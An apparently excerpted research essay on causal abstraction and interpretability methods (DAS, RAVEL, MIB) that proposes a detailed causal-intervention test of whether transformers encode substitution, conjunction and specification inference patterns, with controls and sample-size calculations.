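DAS can only rotate the axes of the hidden state before it swaps some of them. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this restriction. A researcher could use any reversible map, however complicated, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the definition then becomes nearly empty. Any algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

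- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, so no layer loses information.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network already solves the task.

The second and third assumptions roughly explain why. If every input has its own hidden state, a flexible enough map can identify the base and the source from their states, much as a look-up table would. After the swap, it can translate the new combination into a hidden state that makes the network output the algorithm's answer. The map has then computed the answer, and the network has only output it.

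The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, because they don't solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in them by experiment. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects for sameness, the small network they studied reached an IIA of over 80% with random weights. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, untrained Pythia language models reached 100%. They also found a match, though a less accurate one, in two trained models that were too small to learn the task.

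A successful intervention is more informative when the map must be linear, because a linear map can fail. During the training of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the most flexible map had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, even before the model could do the task. The linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

However, a linear map may miss a variable that the network stores in a non-linear form. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found non-linear features, so a failed linear search for substitution would not prove that the model lacks it. They call this a dilemma because they know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be. The non-linear entries that did well in the *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* pose the same problem, since their better scores could come from a better description of the model or from a more powerful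 map.

Even with linear maps, IIA was sometimes higher than the network's accuracy on the task, which suggests that these maps can also learn part of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing any explanation with explicit alternatives, because even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks. For DAS, that means repeating the search on the same architecture with random weights, as Geiger and colleagues did.

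Another safeguard is to test the map on words that were not in its training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible map on new names, IIA was low, although the same kind of map had done well on new sentences with familiar names. Researchers testing substitution should therefore hold out nouns as well as sentences.

### How RAVEL and MIB score a method

Even a subspace that passes these checks may contain more than the intended variable, as the subspace with two nouns did. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for measuring this. It covers five kinds of entity, such as cities and occupations, each with several attributes. A method has to find a separate feature in a model's activity for each attribute.

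Suppose the method has proposed a feature for a city's continent. The benchmark copies that feature from a prompt about Tokyo into two prompts about Paris. "Paris is in the continent of" should now lead to "Asia", while "People in Paris speak" should still lead to "French". The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the intended attribute correctly, and the Iso score is the share that leave the other attributes alone. The final score is

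Disentangle = ½(Cause + Iso).

A swap that replaced Paris with Tokyo entirely would score about 1 on Cause and 0 on Iso, while a swap with no effect would score about 0 on Cause and 1 on Iso. Both would get a combined score of about 0.5, so a score near 0.5 is hard to interpret without the two separate scores. A perfect score may also be impossible, because a model may not store two attributes separately. A city's country, for instance, determines its continent. The benchmark tests methods on entities or prompts that were not in their training data, which guards against some of the overfitting that Sutter and colleagues describe.

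*MIB* covers four tasks and five models, and has two tracks. One scores methods for finding circuits. In the other, researchers submit the location of a variable and a map that separates it from the rest of the hidden state. The benchmark then changes the variable and measures whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

The idea behind Iso would be useful in NLI. After copying the word relation into "The painting shows dogs", a researcher could ask the model which animals the painting shows. If the answer changed from "dogs" to "poodles", the swap had also copied a noun, a mistake that the entailment label would not show.

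### Does an approximate rule count as a rule?

Suppose a variable passes all these tests, but swaps work on only 90% of inputs. Whether the network follows the rule depends partly on what we mean by following a rule. People who understand syllogisms still make mistakes when a conclusion is unbelievable, and we don't usually say that they lack the rule. Wu and colleagues also treat IIA as a matter of degree. At 100%, the algorithm faithfully describes the network under the swaps tested, and at lower scores we can be less confident in using the algorithm as a stand-in for the network.

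The objection is that a network with enough special cases could reach any score, and its designers might never have tested inputs that those cases don't cover. Sutter and colleagues also cite a finding that many different algorithms can fit the same network, so a good fit doesn't show that a particular rule is the right description.

A single percentage can't show whether a network has one general procedure. Two networks could each perform substitution correctly on 90% of items drawn equally from ten subjects. If one makes a few mistakes in every subject, it looks like it has a general procedure that sometimes goes wrong. If the other is perfect on nine subjects and always wrong about minerals, it might have one procedure that doesn't cover minerals, or nine separate ones. Swapping the link between subjects, the test for claim 4, would help distinguish these last two possibilities.

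Other evidence could distinguish a rule from a dense set of special cases. If a researcher trained the model to reject substitutions about birds, a shared rule would probably change its answers about planets too, whereas separate cases might leave them unchanged. Mistakes should also become more common with longer inferences if the model uses a rule, and with rarer content if it uses special cases. The pattern of mistakes is not decisive, because familiar associations could still influence the answers of a model that applies a rule.

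The difference between a general rule and many special cases is one of degree. If a hundred special cases all use the same variable for the link between premises, they are no longer really separate. It is therefore more informative to report which contents share a variable than whether the model has the rule.

This also clarifies the term "quasi-symbolic", which Zhang and colleagues use for inference in their models. A symbol in the strict sense has the same role whatever it is combined with. "Quasi-symbolic" could mean only that a model's conclusions usually have the right form, which their experiments with T5 support. It could also mean that an internal variable works like a symbol over a certain range of inputs. This second claim is much stronger, and researchers can test it only if they state the range. Doan and colleagues come close to stating one. Their variable for relative polarity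 works across several wordings of negation but fails when the source's events do not match, and they do not claim that the models fully implement natural logic.

A complete description of a model would show how many mechanisms contribute to an inference, but two prominent teams now give lower priority to producing one. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but now concentrates more on research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey attributes the change partly to immediate needs, such as finding out why models misbehave. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

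These decisions provide little evidence about whether models contain rules. Neither a network made of special cases nor one with thousands of overlapping rules would have a short description. Testing a single variable is a much smaller job than explaining a whole model. But finding a variable that can be substituted in one place does not rule out a second mechanism elsewhere in the network that reaches the same answers from word associations.

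## A worked test for substitution, conjunction and specification

We propose the following test, which combines the methods described so far to test for the three patterns in a transformer trained without the pattern labels. No one seems to have published a causal test of the EntailmentBank patterns in such a model, although one study comes close for substitution.

### The closest published test

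*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) tested four models, each with two to nine billion parameters, on questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" Because "daxable" is an invented word, the models could not have memorised the answer. The inference is a substitution with one unstated premise, that a corgi is a kind of dog, which the model must already know.

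A model could also answer by similarity, extending the property to anything that resembles a typical dog. To separate the two explanations, the researchers included atypical members of each category and non-members that resemble the category. A bee, for example, is more similar to birds (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82) on a measure fitted to human judgments. The models still answered 79–85% of these questions correctly.

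The researchers then used DAS to learn subspaces for whether the second noun is a kind of the first. On a balanced set of questions, swapping them produced the predicted answer in 80–85% of cases. Where similarity and category membership favoured opposite answers, swapping the same subspaces worked in only 63–67% of cases, with chance at 50%. When similarity was measured by word use, accuracy fell by three to five points.

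Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' hidden states entangle category membership with similarity. But some of the drop probably reflects the models' ordinary errors, which similarity also helped to explain. For example, a model that doesn't classify penguins as birds will fail some of these swaps no matter where it stores category membership.

A yes-or-no question cannot distinguish substitution from conjunction or specification, however. For that, the model has to write the conclusion.

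### One pair of premises, three conclusions

Take the premises "a robin is a kind of bird" and "a bird lays eggs", and read the second as true of every kind of bird. All three patterns then give a valid conclusion, and the conclusions branch like this:

```
a robin ─┬─ lays eggs                                    substitution
         └─ is a kind of bird ─┬─ and a bird lays eggs   conjunction
                               └─ that lays eggs         specification
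```

Every premise pair appears equally often with each pattern, so the subject matter does not predict the pattern. Because of the shared opening, the next word at the end of the prompt is "a" whichever pattern the model is about to use, so a pattern variable found there can't simply represent the next word. The drawback is that the model makes two choices several words apart, and it could make the second by attending to the prompt again.

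The test set needs three kinds of content: familiar facts, false premises ("a robin is a kind of fish" and "a fish has gills"), and invented words ("a wug is a kind of dax" and "a dax has feps"). To check that the results do not depend on particular words, a tester should use a new invented vocabulary for each of three random seeds, as *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) did in its study of how models learn to generalise properties.

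Some pairs should have no link, such as "a robin is a kind of bird" and "a fish has gills". Joining these with "and" is still valid, but substitution and specification give no valid conclusion. A few unlinked pairs should repeat a word, as in "a robin is a kind of bird" and "an ostrich is a kind of bird". The GPT-2 circuit that Kim and colleagues found suppresses a repeated term whether or not the inference is valid, so a model relying on a similar mechanism might output "a robin is a kind of ostrich".

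### The causal model and its predictions

The high-level causal model has one variable for the pattern and four for the terms:

```
member   ← subject of the first premise          (robin)
category ← the kind it belongs to                (bird)
subject  ← subject of the second premise         (bird)
property ← the rest of the second premise        (lays eggs)
pattern  ← substitution, conjunction or specification

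if pattern is conjunction:
    write "a [member] is a kind of [category] and a [subject] [property]"
otherwise, if category and subject differ:
    write "nothing follows"
otherwise, if pattern is substitution:
    write "a [member] [property]"
otherwise:
    write "a [member] is a kind of [category] that [property]"
```

Suppose the base contains the robin premises, and the source contains "a spaniel is a kind of dog" and "a dog has fur". Copying the source's pattern into the base should change the form of the base's conclusion but none of its content words, whichever pattern the base had before.

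| Source's pattern | Source's own conclusion | Predicted conclusion for the base |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | A spaniel has fur | A robin lays eggs |
| Conjunction | A spaniel is a kind of dog and a dog has fur | A robin is a kind of bird and a bird lays eggs |
| Specification | A spaniel is a kind of dog that has fur | A robin is a kind of bird that lays eggs |

Copying a term should do the opposite, keeping the base's pattern and changing one of its words.

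| Copied from the source | Base with substitution | Base with conjunction | Base with specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | A spaniel lays eggs | A spaniel is a kind of bird and a bird lays eggs | A spaniel is a kind of bird that lays eggs |
| Property | A robin has fur | A robin is a kind of bird and a bird has fur | A robin is a kind of bird that has fur |
| Category only | Nothing follows | A robin is a kind of dog and a bird lays eggs | Nothing follows |
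| Subject only | Nothing follows | A robin is a kind of bird and a dog lays eggs | Nothing follows |
| Category and subject | A robin lays eggs | A robin is a kind of dog and a dog lays eggs | A robin is a kind of dog that lays eggs |

Many of these conclusions are false, such as "a spaniel lays eggs", so word associations would not produce them. Copying only the category breaks the link between the premises. If the model still writes "a robin lays eggs", it may have checked the link at an earlier layer, or it may never check it. The unlinked prompts can distinguish these explanations, since a model that never checks the link will also get those prompts wrong.

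A joint swap tests whether the variables combine. Copying the member from the spaniel source and the specification pattern from another source should turn "a robin lays eggs" into "a spaniel is a kind of bird that lays eggs". None of the three prompts alone would produce that sentence.

### Prompting for a pattern

In one condition, the prompt shows the pattern through three worked examples about other subjects. In the other, it names the pattern and defines it without using "and" or "that". Both prompts include an instruction to write "nothing follows" if the pattern gives no valid conclusion.

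The model may process the two conditions differently. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared them using function vectors. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the attention heads that matter most for a task. Adding it to a hidden state can make the model do the task without instructions. Of the 20 most important heads for each kind of prompt, only seven were the same in two 3-billion-parameter Llama models and only four in two 8-billion-parameter ones. A pattern variable that transfers from examples to names would therefore be better evidence of a general rule than one that works within a single condition.

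Giving only the name of the inference type may have too little effect on small models. When Zhang and colleagues added the type's name and description to the prompt, the BLEU score of Llama 3 8B rose only from 0.34 to 0.37. It rose to 0.48 when they also added ten examples of the type. The tester should first check that the model writes the right conclusion for each pattern in both conditions, perhaps using the 85% threshold that Doan and colleagues set.

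A third condition asks only "What follows?", because the other prompts supply the pattern, much as the labels did for T5. If copying "conjunction" into this neutral prompt makes the model join the premises, the variable can also control inference when the prompt doesn't specify a pattern. The reverse swap is an even better test. The tester copies the pattern from a neutral prompt where the model chose substitution on its own into a base prompt with conjunction.

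### Separating the content and training the probe

Doan and colleagues divided 1,000 separate events into 700 for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing. They built all the events from the same 50 names and a short list of verbs, places and objects, so a test event was a new combination of familiar words. For the three patterns, the split should separate the words themselves, so that if "bird" is in the test set, no bird and no property of birds appears in training. With 40 everyday categories, 20 could be used for training, ten for choosing the layer and ten for the final test.

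The probe reads the last token of the prompt and predicts one of three patterns. A bag-of-words classifier given only the premises will score 33%, because each pair of premises occurs with all three patterns. Given the whole prompt, it could succeed by finding the word "conjunction". The tester should therefore train the probe on prompts that give examples of the pattern and test it on prompts that name the pattern, and vice versa.

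The random colour labels suggested as a control for the label-trained models can also serve as a second baseline here. If a probe predicts the pattern no better than it predicts the colour, it may only be detecting words from the prompt.

The probe's results shouldn't determine where to make the swaps. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) ranked attention heads once by how consistently their outputs reflected a task across prompt formats, and again by how much they affected the answer. In Llama 3.1 70B, the top 50 heads in each ranking had only one in common.

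### Making and scoring the swaps

DAS can learn a separate subspace for each variable at every second layer. The best token for the term variables probably changes with depth. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes swaps between sentences such as "the linguist will see the student" and "the actor will see the student", after which the model had to name the subject. The swaps worked at the subject in early layers and at the final token in late ones. An early swap at "robin" is little different from editing the prompt, so a successful swap of a term variable is more informative at a later token.

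To swap the pattern, the tester can first follow *StateSwap* (2026), which replaced hidden states only while the model processed the prompt and then let it generate text normally. Suppose the source uses conjunction and the base uses specification. If the model attends to the base's instructions again after writing "a robin is a kind of bird", it will continue with "that", following the base's pattern instead of the source's. If the first attempt fails, repeating the swap at each generated word would show whether this renewed attention was the cause.

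Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences would favour short conclusions. The tester can instead multiply the probabilities at the branches:

- Substitution: *P*("lays")
- Conjunction: *P*("is") × *P*("and")
- Specification: *P*("is") × *P*("that")

The conclusion with the highest value counts as the model's choice. Even a badly damaged model would have a highest value, so the score needs a minimum. *Test, then Route* (2026) counts a changed answer only if the possible answers together keep at least 30% of the probability. The same rule would work for the three values here. The tester should also read the sentences the model writes, especially when the predicted answer is "nothing follows".

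*Test, then Route* also measures partial effects. Let *D* be the raw score of "is" minus that of "lays". The effect of a swap is

*R* = (*D* after the swap − *D* for the base) / (*D* for the source − *D* for the base).

If *D* is −4 for the base, 4 for the source and 2 after the swap, *R* is 6/8, or 0.75. The swap has moved *D* three-quarters of the way from its base value to its source value.

### Controls against copying

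The source and base never share content words, so if "spaniel" or "fur" appears in the conclusion after a pattern swap, the swap copied more than the pattern. Another check is to use a source with the same pattern as the base, in which case the swap should not change the base's conclusion.

Copying the output format is harder to rule out. Opiełka and colleagues extracted function vectors for antonyms from three kinds of prompt and added them to a prompt ending in "salty". The vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because answers in those prompts began with one. The vector from French prompts raised the probability of fragments of French words.

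Some sources in our test should therefore be in French, and others should have conclusions in capital letters. When we copy conjunction from a French source into an English base, the model should join the premises with "and", not "et". We should also swap random subspaces of the same size as the learned ones, and compare each learned subspace with the whole hidden state to check for a dormant direction.

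### How many swaps are enough

If the model chose among the three conclusions at random, it would match the prediction one time in three. With *n* = 200 swaps, the standard error of that rate is

√(⅓ × ⅔ / 200) ≈ 0.033,

or 3.3 points. A score below about 40% is therefore hard to distinguish from chance. A score of 80% would have a standard error of 2.8 points, and 200 swaps per condition would usually be enough to tell it from 90%.

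A location with no influence can also score 33%, because the conclusion should stay the same in three of the nine combinations of base and source pattern. The tester should report the other six separately, where a swap with no effect scores zero. At 200 swaps per combination, the test needs 1,800 for each kind of prompt. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) used 1,000 interventions in most of its experiments and 100 per condition for a model that needed more compute. With 100 swaps, the standard error at chance would be 4.7 percentage points.

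These figures assume independent swaps, but two swaps about birds may succeed or fail together. If each group of *m* swaps shares a category and their results have a correlation of *r*, then *n* swaps are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

With ten test categories, 20 swaps in each and a correlation of 0.1 between swaps in the same category, the 200 swaps provide only as much information as about 69 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 5.7 points. Invented words largely avoid this problem because every swap can use new ones.

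### New phrasing and natural text

The tester then freezes the subspaces and tests them on other wordings. A pattern learned from "a robin is a kind of bird" should also work for "robins are birds" and "birds lay eggs", which conjunction combines into "robins are birds and birds lay eggs".

EntailmentBank can supply more natural sentences, such as the 75 substitutions that Lee and colleagues labelled. Their scheme puts specification and conjunction in one category, so someone would have to separate the two. For each substitution, two annotators could write conjunction and specification conclusions where they make sense and remove any invalid steps. With 75 items, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about nine points, enough to detect a large failure to transfer but not a small one.

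### What each result would mean

The tester should fix the thresholds before running the final test and judge each variable by its worst control. The table uses the four claims about encoding a rule: that the answers fit the pattern, that a probe can decode it, that the model uses it, and that the same variable works across different contents and combines with other variables.

| Result | Claim | Verdict |
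|---|---|---|
| The model writes the right conclusions for familiar, false and invented content, and rejects unlinked premises where it should | 1 | Supported |
| It writes "a robin has gills" from unlinked premises | 1 | Not supported; it has learned the form of the conclusion but not the condition for it |
| The probe works on new words and transfers between examples and names | 2 | Supported, if it clearly beats the baselines |
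| The probe works only on the kind of prompt used to train it | 2 | Weak; it may be detecting the prompt's wording |
| Pattern swaps give the source's pattern with the base's words, and random subspaces do not | 3 | Supported |
| The probe works, but no swap has the predicted effect | 3 | Not supported at the locations and with the method tested |
| Pattern swaps work among animals but not between animals and minerals | 4 | Not supported; the variable may cover only some subjects |
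| Swaps work across subjects and kinds of prompt, and joint swaps give the predicted sentence | 4 | Supported for the range tested |
| Substitution passes every test and specification fails | 1–4 | A separate verdict for each pattern |

Most of the likely mistakes leave a recognisable sign in the results:

| Mistake | Sign |
|---|---|
| Training and test items share words | The score falls sharply on new nouns |
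| The prompt gives the pattern away to the probe | A bag-of-words classifier does equally well |
| The swap copies the source's answer | The source's nouns appear in the base's conclusion |
| The swap copies the output format | The conclusion switches to French or capital letters |
| The swap damages the hidden state | All three conclusions become improbable |
| The model reads the base's instructions again | The first branch follows the source and the second follows the base |
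| DAS is fitting the answers by itself | It does equally well on a network with random weights |
| The subspace uses a dormant direction | Swapping it works, but swapping the whole hidden state does not |
| The tester chose the best layer using test items | The score falls when the tester repeats the test on fresh items |
| An average hides a failed control | One kind of swap scores close to zero |
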